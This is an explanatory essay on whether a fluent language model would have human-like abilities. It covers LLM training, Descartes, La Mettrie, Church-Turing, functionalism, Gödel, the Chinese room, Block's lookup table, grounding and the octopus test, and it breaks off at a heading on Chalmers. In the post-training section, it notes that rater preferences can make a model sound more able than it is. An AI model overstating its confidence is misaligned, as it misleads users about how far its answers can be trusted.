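# Would a fluent language model have human-like abilities, given that humans are biological machines?

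## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. It can write by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text. This lets ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all run on such models, hold long conversations in prose that reads like a person's.

Many people who try a fluent language model ask the same question. Humans are physical things that can be described as biological machines, and they talk. If a language model is also a machine that talks, shouldn't it also be able to do the rest of what people do, such as plan a journey, learn a trade or notice that a friend is upset?

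OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has defended both parts of this argument. In a speech at the University of Toronto, he called the brain "a biological computer" and inferred that a digital computer should be able to do the same things, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. Earlier, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system that predicts text well enough must understand the reality behind the text, including the people who wrote it.

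### The four steps

Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. Human abilities are the work of a physical mechanism. (False if some ability needs a part that is not physical, as Descartes believed and La Mettrie denied.)
2. Another mechanism could have them. (False if the abilities depend on living tissue, or on some process that no other machine can reproduce.)
3. Using language draws on the rest of those abilities. (False if people can speak and write well while their reasoning, knowledge and social sense contribute little.)
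4. A system that masters language must therefore have acquired them. (False if there is a way to produce good language that gets round the abilities people use for it.)

If humans are machines, then some machine can do what humans do, but the first two steps don't show that a language model is such a machine. A washing machine is also a physical mechanism, and it can't hold a conversation. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to complete the argument, but step 3 is about people and step 4 is about any system. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because even if people need to reason in order to talk, some other system might not.

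Step 3 feels obvious because ordinary talk draws on so many abilities besides language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) gives everyday examples. Saying "Not all birds can fly" takes knowledge of the world, telling a fifteen-year-old that bars are off limits takes a little reasoning, and asking for a lift expresses a goal. Listeners therefore treat speech as evidence of how the speaker thinks, and Turing's imitation game, a test of machine intelligence by conversation, relies on the same habit. Mahowald and colleagues consider it a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language.

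Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, are much more sympathetic to the argument. In their view, a vocabulary is a store of abstractions that earlier generations worked out, so a powerful enough learner that becomes good at predicting text will pick up much of the structure of the world as humans see it. Very few people could invent number words, for example, but people readily learn them along with the rest of a language. The two groups disagree less than the word "fallacy" suggests. Both accept that models acquire some non-linguistic abilities from text, since people put so much of what they know into writing. They disagree about how extensive these abilities are and whether prediction is enough to produce them.

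### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers call these strengths weights, and a large model has billions of them. The network takes in numbers, transforms them at each layer, and outputs numbers. A representation is a pattern of activity inside the network that stands for something, such as a word or the subject of a sentence. Researchers use the same term for patterns of activity in a brain. The network forms its representations during training, without programmers specifying them. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the calculation at each point in a text draw on what came before. "Attention" is a loose name, and Lupyan and colleagues warn against taking it to mean human attention.

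Software first cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model handles. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains. The sentence "The glass fell on the floor and broke." would typically give nine tokens, one for each of its eight words and one for the full stop. A rare word such as "glassblower" might take two or three. Each token has an identifying number, and the network calculates with those numbers.

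Given the text "The glass fell on the floor and", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might assign 50% to "broke", 30% to "shattered", 5% to "rolled" and almost nothing to "sang" (the figures are invented). To write, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. It can write a whole essay by repeating these steps.

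Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to make these predictions. The software compares the probabilities with the token that really came next in some existing text, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the right token received. With "broke" at 50% the penalty is 0.69; at 5% it would have been 3.0. For a text of *n* tokens the total is

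$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

and an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, according to the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026). The work occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, by the figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

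*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces the idea back to the mathematician Andrey Markov and to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who used single characters as tokens and a table of counts in place of a network. In the running example, a table that looks back two words would use only "floor and", so it would give "broke" the same chance whether a glass or a rubber ball fell. A network can do better only if its weights somehow encode the difference. This gives step 4 some support, since good prediction seems to require something like knowledge of glass and rubber. But the training procedure leaves open whether that something resembles what a person knows or is a very detailed record of which words occur together.

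Developers do not supply the knowledge by hand, and today's models begin training with nothing like a dictionary. According to a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), most people in AI in 1983 expected that humans would have to deliberately build the link between words and meanings into the machine.

A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, does little except continue text. In a test described in a University of New Mexico explainer, a base model given the line "List three causes of World War I" listed no causes. It continued as if the line had appeared on a homework-help website, adding user names and timestamps. If someone types "The glass fell on the floor and broke. What should I do?", a base model may continue the story instead of giving advice.

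Post-training turns this into an assistant that recommends shoes and a broom. Developers train the model on good answers that people have written. They also ask people to rate competing answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model to score well with it. For tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, they reward the model for correct answers. If raters prefer a confident, smooth answer to a hedged one, training on their ratings will make the model sound more able than it is.

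Post-training also complicates step 4, which attributes a model's other abilities to its mastery of language. Lupyan and colleagues describe this later training as relatively small and say that its success depends on a large base model. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computation when the model is in use. In a later interview by Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever repeated a claim from Twitter that companies now use more computing power for training by reward than for pretraining. Both stages contribute, but if a model became good at mathematics through long training on graded mathematics problems, there is little reason to attribute that skill to learning language.

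Much of the extra computation at the time of use goes into a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube", while one that wrote out its reasoning tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settled on the coffee bean. The extra text helps because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use partial results.

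A text-only model is trained only on written text, while a multimodal model also takes in images, sound or other signals. In a common design, software divides a photograph of the broken glass into patches and converts each patch into numbers of the same form as those for words. The network then predicts text from both together. This difference matters for grounding, which is the connection between a word and what it stands for, made through the senses, action or a community of speakers. A person who uses the word "glass" has spent years drinking from glasses and washing them. A camera gives a model some of that experience, and a body would give it more. Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts. The term is also used for the claim that thought depends on having such a body.

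A language model is only one component of a product such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software. When such a system multiplies two numbers by running a calculator program, the ability belongs to the whole system rather than to the language model alone.

### Fluency and ability

Fluency here means producing grammatical, fitting language that readers cannot reliably tell from a person's. Mahowald and colleagues print several programs' continuations of "The meaning of life is". A program based on a table of three-word sequences from *Moby-Dick* continues with "gulped and gone" and then becomes incoherent. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produces grammatical English that makes little sense, including the remark that "everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". GPT-4 answers that the meaning of life varies with a person's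 beliefs and experiences, which could have been written by a person. Only GPT-4's answer is fluent by this definition. Lupyan and colleagues hold that people and detection methods can no longer reliably separate the best models' text from human text. They add that model text in bulk is more uniform, but the definition here concerns single texts.

An ability is something a system can do reliably across a range of cases, including cases unlike those in its training. One right answer does not establish an ability, because a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may only have stored a very common sentence.

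Mahowald and colleagues divide command of language into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. A speaker who has it writes "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", choosing "are" despite the singular "bedroom" next to it. Functional competence is using language to reason, know and act in the world. Someone who says "The glass fell on the floor and broke" to stop a barefoot child at the kitchen door uses both. Lupyan and colleagues doubt that the division suits language models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that nobody builds the division into these models, and whether training produces it anyway is an open question.

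Given this distinction, "masters language" in step 4 could mean two things. If it includes functional competence, the step is nearly true by definition, because mastering language would already include reasoning and knowledge. The open question is then whether any model has mastered language in that sense. If it means only formal competence, or fluency, step 4 is a stronger claim that could easily be wrong. The newcomer asks about a fluent model, so the argument depends on this stronger claim.

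### Three meanings of "similar to a human"

"Human-like abilities" can mean at least three things. A model has the same results as people if it does a task as well as they do, by whatever means. It has the same profile if it is strong and weak at the same tasks as people. It has the same process if it reaches its results through inner workings like theirs.

A pocket calculator shows the difference between results, process and profile. To multiply 48 by 37, a person might work out 48 × 30 = 1,440 and 48 × 7 = 336, then add them to get 1,776. The calculator also gives 1,776, faster and with fewer mistakes, so its results on arithmetic match or beat a person's. Its process is different, since it switches circuits that represent zeros and ones. Its profile is also very different from a person's. Longer numbers lead people to make more mistakes but have little effect on the calculator, which can't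 do anything besides arithmetic, such as read a bill or explain what multiplication is for.

The calculator also shows that an inference can be sound for people but fail for machines. A person who multiplies large numbers in seconds can almost certainly read, follow instructions and keep accounts, but the same can't be assumed of a calculator. A defender of step 4 can fairly reply that multiplication has a short, exact procedure, whereas nobody has found one for conversation, which can turn to any subject. This makes it less likely that a machine could converse using a narrow trick, but it doesn't show that the machine would have to do it the way humans do.

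Similar results on one task are therefore weak evidence of a similar process. A shared profile of strengths and weaknesses is better evidence, particularly if it includes the same mistakes. But language models learn from human writing and could copy a human mistake without sharing its cause. Current models also lack the human profile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged" because they excel at difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. Sutskever, despite his confidence in digital brains, told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations.

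These comparisons are all about ability, meaning what a system can do, which other people can test. Whether the system is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience at all, is a separate question, because a system might conceivably have either without the other.

### Which evidence tests which step

| Kind of evidence | Step it tests | Kind of similarity it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument about minds, machines and bodies | 1 and 2; also 3, where thinkers claim that language needs a body | Mostly process |
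| Mathematics of prediction | 4: what low prediction error can guarantee | Results, and sometimes process |
| People who have lost language but not other abilities, or the reverse | 3 | Process in humans |
| Experiments on the insides of models | 4: what a model picked up from text | Process |
| Comparisons with brain recordings | 4, on the reading that the abilities work as they do in people | Process |
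| Studies of how models and children learn | 4: whether language alone supplied the ability | Profile and process |
| Tests that models and people both take | 4 | Results and profile |
| Models at work on computers and in robots | 4, outside the examination room | Results |

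## What follows from humans being machines

The idea that people are machines is older than the computer. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes explained the heartbeat mechanically, like the motion of a clock, and called the body "a machine made by the hands of God". He made an exception for reason, which he attributed to a soul that matter could not produce, and much of his evidence for this exception was that people can talk.

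Descartes imagined machines that looked and acted like people, and he proposed two tests for telling them from real people. The first was whether they could hold a conversation. He thought a machine might utter words that suited what was happening to it, such as asking what you wanted when touched in one place and crying out in pain when touched in another. But it could never arrange words "variously so as appositely to reply to what is said in its presence", as even the dullest person can. The second test was whether they could do the full range of things people do. Machines might do many things better than people, as clocks do in measuring time, but they would fail at others.

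Both tests rest on the same reasoning. Descartes wrote that reason is "an universal instrument", available on every occasion, whereas the parts of a machine "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". He thought it "morally impossible" (too unlikely to take seriously) that a machine could have enough arrangements for everything that happens in life. His argument is partly that there are too many situations and too few parts. This works well against a machine with a separate mechanism for each response, but badly against a computer, which can combine a small set of operations in an enormous number of ways.

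Descartes was wrong to predict that no machine could converse as people do, at least in typed conversation. His prediction that machines would lack the range of human abilities has held up better, since today's models do some tasks well and others badly.

Descartes also held a strong form of step 3, because he thought that talking sensibly takes reason. The newcomer's argument keeps this claim but drops his claim that no machine could talk sensibly. Because he thought such a machine would never exist, his view doesn't help us decide whether it would have to have reason.

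A century later the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie, in *Man a Machine* (1747), removed the exception. He called the soul "but an empty word" and thought that people needed only "a few more wheels, a few more springs" than the most perfect animals. His evidence included a frog's heart, which can beat for an hour or more outside the body, and a rooster he had seen run until it hit a wall after its head was cut off. These cases show that bodies can move without a soul to direct them, but they are weak evidence about thought. For thought, he relied on the observation that it develops along with the bodily organs. Neurologists now have much better evidence for step 1, such as the loss of particular abilities after damage to particular parts of the brain.

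La Mettrie used "machine" to mean organised matter that moves itself. Livers and oak trees are both machines by this definition. Someone can accept that people are machines in this sense without believing that people are computers, or that computers are like people.

### From some machine to this machine

As with the washing machine, being a machine is not enough to give a language model human abilities. Write *M(x)* for "*x* is a machine", *H(x)* for "*x* has human abilities" and *m* for the language model. The inference then fails:

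$$\exists x\,\big(M(x) \wedge H(x)\big) \;\text{ and }\; M(m) \quad\not\Rightarrow\quad H(m)$$

Steps 1 and 2 remove one objection to the claim that a fluent language model would have human-like abilities, namely that the model is only a machine. Supporting the claim requires a further argument, and people who offer one often appeal to a thesis about computation or to one of two related ideas about the mind.

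The Church-Turing thesis goes back to the 1930s, when the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave exact definitions of calculation by fixed rules. The original thesis is that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can work out anything that a person could work out with pencil, paper and a fixed set of rules. It doesn't cover brains, but a much bolder physical version does, because it holds that a computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. If that is right and the brain is physical, a computer could in principle simulate a person's brain, and so produce the words that person would type. The physical version is an unproven conjecture about nature, but nobody has found a process that clearly violates it.

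In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives the extreme example of an imaginary computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It calculates how the particles move when light from a screen reaches your eyes, and gets your replies from the movement of your simulated fingers. Block concedes that perhaps no computer could do this. Even in principle, the computer would need a complete measurement of a particular person. Pretraining doesn't provide one, because text records only some of the output of its writer's brain and almost nothing of the activity inside it.

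So the physical thesis implies that some program would produce human results. It doesn't imply that adjusting weights to predict text will arrive at that program or at anything close to it. It also puts no limit on time or memory, while a real transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token. (A chain of thought adds to the calculation, but only by a finite amount.)

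The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that, according to functionalism, something is a mental state because of its causal role, just as something is a doorstop because it holds a door open. Pain, for instance, might be whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing, worry and a wish for the pain to stop. In the simplest version, which Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, mental states are the states of a Turing machine.

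If functionalism is true, running on silicon does not prevent a language model from having beliefs or understanding. But functionalism defines a mental state partly by its causal relations to other internal states, as when worry leads to a wish, so the right outward behaviour is not enough. To know whether a fluent model believes anything, a functionalist has to find out how it is organised inside. Someone could therefore accept functionalism and still conclude that current models have no beliefs.

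Multiple realisability is the claim that different materials can support the same mental state. It is part of functionalism's appeal, because it means creatures from another planet could feel pain without human nerves. Critics object to the claim by imagining stranger materials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block imagined the population of China telephoning one another in the same pattern in which neurons fire, and asked whether the nation would be in pain. Such objections are strongest when applied to experience. The claim is much easier to accept for abilities, because engineers routinely produce the same ability with different materials. For example, a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. But most pieces of quartz don't keep time, and multiple realisability doesn't provide a way to identify which silicon systems have which abilities.

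Systems that use different methods can have the same abilities, as can systems made of different materials. Block supposes that humans meet Martians who trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species think by quite different mechanisms, much as two engineers might design reasoning machines differently, one drawing inferences directly from English sentences and the other translating them into a logical notation first. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that the Martians aren't intelligent. A language model could likewise reason differently from a person, so a difference in process alone does not refute step 4 if that step is only about results.

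### The argument from Gödel

The best-known attempt to prove that no computer could match the human mind uses mathematical logic. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. If the argument worked, step 2 would fail for computers but might still hold for some other kind of machine.

The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns any set of axioms and rules, *F*, that a computer could apply and that covers basic arithmetic. *F* must also be consistent, meaning it never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, *G*, that is true exactly when *F* does not prove it. If *F* proved *G*, it would contradict itself. So *F* does not prove *G*, which means *G* is true.

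Suppose that some program can prove everything that a human mathematician can. Its proofs follow some set of rules *F*. But the mathematician can use Gödel's reasoning to see that *G* is true, and *F* can't prove *G*, so the program doesn't match her. The same argument applies to any other program, so Lucas and Penrose conclude that human mathematical thought goes beyond what any program can do.

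The usual reply is that Gödel's reasoning supports only a conditional statement:

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G$$

*F* itself can prove this statement. To assert *G*, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. But *F* is supposed to describe all of her mathematical ability, so it would presumably be enormous, and she has no obvious way to check it for contradictions. Good mathematicians have missed contradictions before, most famously Gottlob Frege in his own system for arithmetic. Unless she knows that *F* is consistent, she is no better off than the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions responses to Penrose by the philosopher David Chalmers and others, and few logicians have supported the argument.

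Even a successful version of the argument would have little to do with the abilities the newcomer asks about. It concerns the ability to recognise certain truths about formal systems, an ability most people never use. A computer that lacked it might still plan a journey or notice that a friend was upset. Penrose thinks that the brain is physical but depends on processes that no computer can simulate. He therefore disputes the physical Church-Turing thesis, but he does not dispute step 1 or argue for a soul.

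### The Chinese room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, also accepts that people are machines. To the question of whether a machine could think, he answers, "We are precisely such machines." He allows that beings made of other stuff, such as Martians, might think, and compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis could use a chemistry without chlorophyll. He objects to the idea that running the right program is enough for thinking. Searle (1990) later stressed that whether a program is enough is a completely different question from whether a machine can think, because it concerns programs in the abstract and not the physical systems that run them.

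His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers took this to show that the program understood the story.

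Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room, running a computer program by hand. People pass him a story and some questions in Chinese characters, and he uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. With enough practice and a good enough rulebook, his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers", but he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Because he can run the program without understanding any of the Chinese, he concludes that running a program isn't sufficient for understanding.

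According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, Searle argues, but still not understand Chinese.

*Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), apparently by the computer scientist John McCarthy, answers Searle with the example of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, two characters who share one body. Jekyll may understand what Hyde does not. The philosopher David Cole made a similar point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be true of Searle or express his beliefs. If anyone understands the questions, it is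 someone else, created by the program.

These replies show that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the room understands Chinese, though they don't prove that it does. A whole can have properties that its parts lack. The man's experience is also a poor guide to a program as large as a language model. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce one token. Doing one a second without sleep, the man would spend more than 3,000 years on each token. Searle needs only that this be possible in principle, but few people can have a reliable intuition about what such a system would understand.

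The dispute matters less for ability than for understanding, because Searle accepts that the room behaves like a Chinese speaker and denies only that it understands. If someone asked the room in Chinese how to treat a burn, its advice would be as good as a native speaker's. The Chinese room is therefore no evidence that a program will fail at anything. People often predict that a language model will make some mistake because it "doesn't really understand". They may be right, but they need a different argument, since Searle's example assumes that the room always answers as well as a native speaker. Because the example assumes this, it also doesn't show that any program can perform so well. Another response to Searle is to put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, which raises the problem of grounding.

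### Block's lookup table

The same 1981 paper by Block describes an imaginary machine that produces human-like conversation simply by looking up stored replies. From every conversation that two people could type in an hour, a large team of programmers keeps those in which the second party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They store these conversations on a tape. When someone types an opening remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. When the person types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

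This machine has a sensible reply to anything anyone might type, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers worked out every reply in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the person copying the moves can play chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

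McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the verdict. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure, rather than a team of programmers, could turn it into an equivalent table. Software engineers do something similar when they speed up a program by storing answers it would otherwise recalculate. McDermott argues that if the original model had thoughts, it would be arbitrary to deny them to the optimised version. His argument requires such a model to be possible, which Block's example does not rule out.

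Both agree about what the table can do. If someone types "What's 347 + 702?", the table contains 1,049, and programmers could add a realistic pause before the reply. If someone asks for help with a journey, it contains a good itinerary. Anything that replies sensibly to every possible request has most of the results of human thought, as far as typing can convey them. But the table shows that it is logically possible for a system to talk like a person without working anything out as it goes along, so sensible replies alone don't prove that a system reasons its way to them.

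Whether such a thing could exist is another matter. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A table for texts of one token needs 50,000 entries, a table for two tokens needs 2.5 billion, and a table for three needs 125 trillion. For conversations of 1,000 tokens, which is a few minutes of talk, the number is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so with one entry per atom, the table could cover sequences of at most 17 tokens, or about one sentence.

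Most of those entries are gibberish, and Block's table would leave them out, but it would still be enormous. If only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10^1,000 conversations, or about 10^301 if only two did.

Block knew that his machine was impractical. In response to an estimate that an hour's talk allows 10^1,500 conversations, he says the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold in every imaginable case. He also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English. That still leaves more than 10^2,900 possible sequences of 1,000 words, including nonsensical ones. McDermott reports that the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot object that a table too big to exist is irrelevant to Turing's test if the test is meant for the actual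 world. The newcomer's question is also about the actual world, so the same objection applies to it.

No real language model can be such a table. Ten trillion tokens of training text contain at most 10^13 different stretches of 1,000 tokens, so almost every possible conversation is absent from the training data. Even a trillion weights would be far too few to hold an entry for each one. If the model replies sensibly across a large share of possible conversations, it must use the same weights for vast numbers of them. In this sense it must compress, which means producing the replies from something far smaller than a list of them. It can do so only by using what the cases have in common, for example that glasses, vases and light bulbs all tend to break when they fall.

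This helps the defender of step 4, because it rules out the simplest way to get fluent conversation without any of the abilities behind it. But there are many ways to compress, and some are simple. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist with a short list of tricks. In Block's description, the word "father" in the remark "My father is afraid of everybody" triggered a stock question asking what else came to mind about him. ELIZA could respond to an unlimited number of remarks with about two hundred lines of code, but it fooled people only briefly. Current models do far better over a far wider range, so it is very unlikely that they use only such tricks. They could still combine stored phrases, shallow rules and something more like knowledge in proportions unlike a person's.

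Even perfect compression can take different forms. A table of weekdays for every date in four centuries has 146,097 entries. One short method replaces the table by counting the days since a known date and taking the remainder after division by seven. Another uses the fact that 4 April, 6 June and 8 August always fall on the same weekday as one another, and counts from the nearest such date. Both methods are always right, but they share few steps. So a model that gives the right weekdays without room to store the table must have found some short method, but it may not be the one humans use. Some researchers also argue that learning human-like cognition from data is computationally intractable.

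A compressed method can also be right in every case anyone has checked and wrong elsewhere. Someone who counts from a date in the 1990s and treats every fourth year as a leap year will get every date from March 1900 to February 2100 right. This method is simpler than the full calendar rule, and testing it only on twentieth-century dates after February 1900 would not reveal the error. Testing it on a date in 1850 would, because 1900 was not a leap year.

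## Whether thinking needs senses and a body

However well a language model compresses its training text, it has still learned only from text. A number of philosophers, linguists and computer scientists argue that a system without senses or a body can't really think or understand what it writes. They object to step 4, because a machine that learned language only from text would have missed something that people bring to language. Their argument doesn't challenge steps 1 and 2, since a machine could have cameras and limbs.

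### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined having to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition consists of more characters that you have to look up. Someone who already speaks another language might manage this with great difficulty, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts using languages they knew and their experience of the world. But Harnad thinks someone learning Chinese as a first language this way would only go from one string of characters to another, and never learn what any of them mean.

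The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could mean anything to a system that connects them only to other symbols. Harnad argued that a computer's symbols, like the words in a book, mean something only to the people who read them.

He also proposed a solution. Someone who sees horses forms inner copies of the shapes they cast on her retina, which are enough for telling two horses apart. To identify an animal as a horse, she also needs a detector for the features that distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else. Once she has such detectors for "horse" and "stripes", she can learn new words from descriptions that use them. If she hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can recognise the first zebra she meets, because "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

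For Harnad, people can talk about things they haven't experienced, as long as they have connected a starting set of words directly to the world. A text-only model has no such set.

It is less clear that Harnad's problem applies to language models. He was writing about programs that follow explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and he treated neural networks separately, suggesting that one could learn the features of horses. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats his problem as one for symbolic AI only. But the network he proposed would receive something like images, whereas a text-only model receives token numbers, which are as arbitrary as the characters in the dictionary, so replacing rules with weights doesn't obviously help. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), several authors hold that the problem extends to other kinds of representation, and *A Primer on Computational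 Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still describes text as ungrounded.

The dictionary is also a poor comparison because it contains little beyond definitions, while a language model's training text includes trillions of tokens of stories, manuals and arguments that describe a great deal about how things behave. Someone who read all that text would have far more to go on than Harnad's student, though she would still never have seen the things it describes.

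Harnad's test for grounding is whether a system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. *Language Writ Large* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. T2 only requires a machine to converse like a person, while T3 also requires it to act like one in the physical world, with its words connected to what it sees and does. A text-only model can't attempt T3. For example, it might describe a zebra well, but it couldn't go to a zoo and point to one.

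### The octopus test

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and a pair (*e*, *i*) belongs to *M* if people can use *e* to convey *i*. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent that someone open a particular window. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. A text-only model is pretrained on expressions but never on intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text could teach it *M*.

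In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and communicate by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because replies only have to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks B how it worked. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, since she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't offer anything useful. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it generated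 "You're not going to get away with this!" Its suggestions in response to a more elaborate prompt included punching the bear and running to the store.

Bender and Koller are surely right that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and the same would be true of any system that had only ever received text. They also predict that the octopus's lack of meaning would eventually show in the conversation itself, and that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". The bear example no longer supports this prediction. The octopus had read only two islanders' messages, while a language model's training text includes plenty of advice about bears. A current assistant would probably tell A to stay calm, make herself look large and back away slowly.

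Bender and Koller anticipate the reply that more text would help. They answer that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a model that doesn't learn their relation *M* can compress text instead of memorising responses, and every real model has to compress.

Bender and Koller suggested that adding three and five would be beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. GPT-2 continued "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in the same year as their paper, could add two-digit numbers after only this kind of training.

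Even if the octopus argument is sound, it applies most clearly to a text-only base model, which most ChatGPT users have never talked to. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from examples in which people have marked how one sentence relates to another. They argue that a model trained on the code of computer programs, but not on the results of running them, can't learn what the programs do unless the code happens to include tests that list inputs with the correct outputs. Such tests would give the model partial grounding. The ratings and checked answers used in post-training provide similar information.

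### What text leaves out

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, the psychologists Lake and Murphy (2020) describe what people can do because they know a word. Someone who knows "knife" can remark that the knife on the table is dirty, ask for one to cut butter, and pick one up carefully when asked. She can also work out what a new combination such as "butter knife" means, and change her beliefs when told that knives go on the right. A text-only model connects "knife", "blade" and "sharp" only to each other and to other words.

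Lake and Murphy ask for representations that could describe the world if someone attached a camera or an arm to the model, but they don't insist that it have either. They also doubt that pictures alone are enough. Someone without a knife might open a parcel with her keys because she knows what a knife is for, and a photograph of a knife doesn't show that.

Lake and Murphy's tests of two early models made the problem look severe. They asked BERT, a Google model from 2018, to classify 31 animals as birds, insects, mammals or fish, once in the singular and once in the plural. The two answers disagreed for about half of the animals. For example, BERT classified squirrels as mammals but a squirrel as a bird. Current assistants rarely make mistakes like this, so the results are better evidence about BERT than about the limits of text. Lake and Murphy also mainly claim that such models don't explain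 how people understand words, and they grant that engineers can often build useful systems without explaining that.

The philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue in *AI and the limits of language* (2022) that a system trained on language alone would not approximate human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe". They argue that language can carry only a small part of human knowledge. It is good at describing objects, properties and relations in general terms, but bad at describing irregular shapes, complicated mechanisms and the movements needed to surf a wave. They also point out that reading a score is different from hearing the music, and that neither gives you the skill to play it.

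Some of Browning and LeCun's examples are out of date. The systems they describe could explain long division but not do it, and remembered only about a paragraph of a conversation. Current models can do long division and take in whole books. Browning and LeCun thought these failures came from the nature of language, so they should have persisted as long as models learned mainly from text. Instead, larger models and better training fixed them.

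Surfing is a better example, because no description is detailed enough to teach it by itself. This part of the argument would hold even if a text-only model understood every word it read. But it isn't an argument against machines in general, since Browning and LeCun think neural networks are particularly good at learning this kind of know-how when they get the right data.

### Chalmers and the pure thinker

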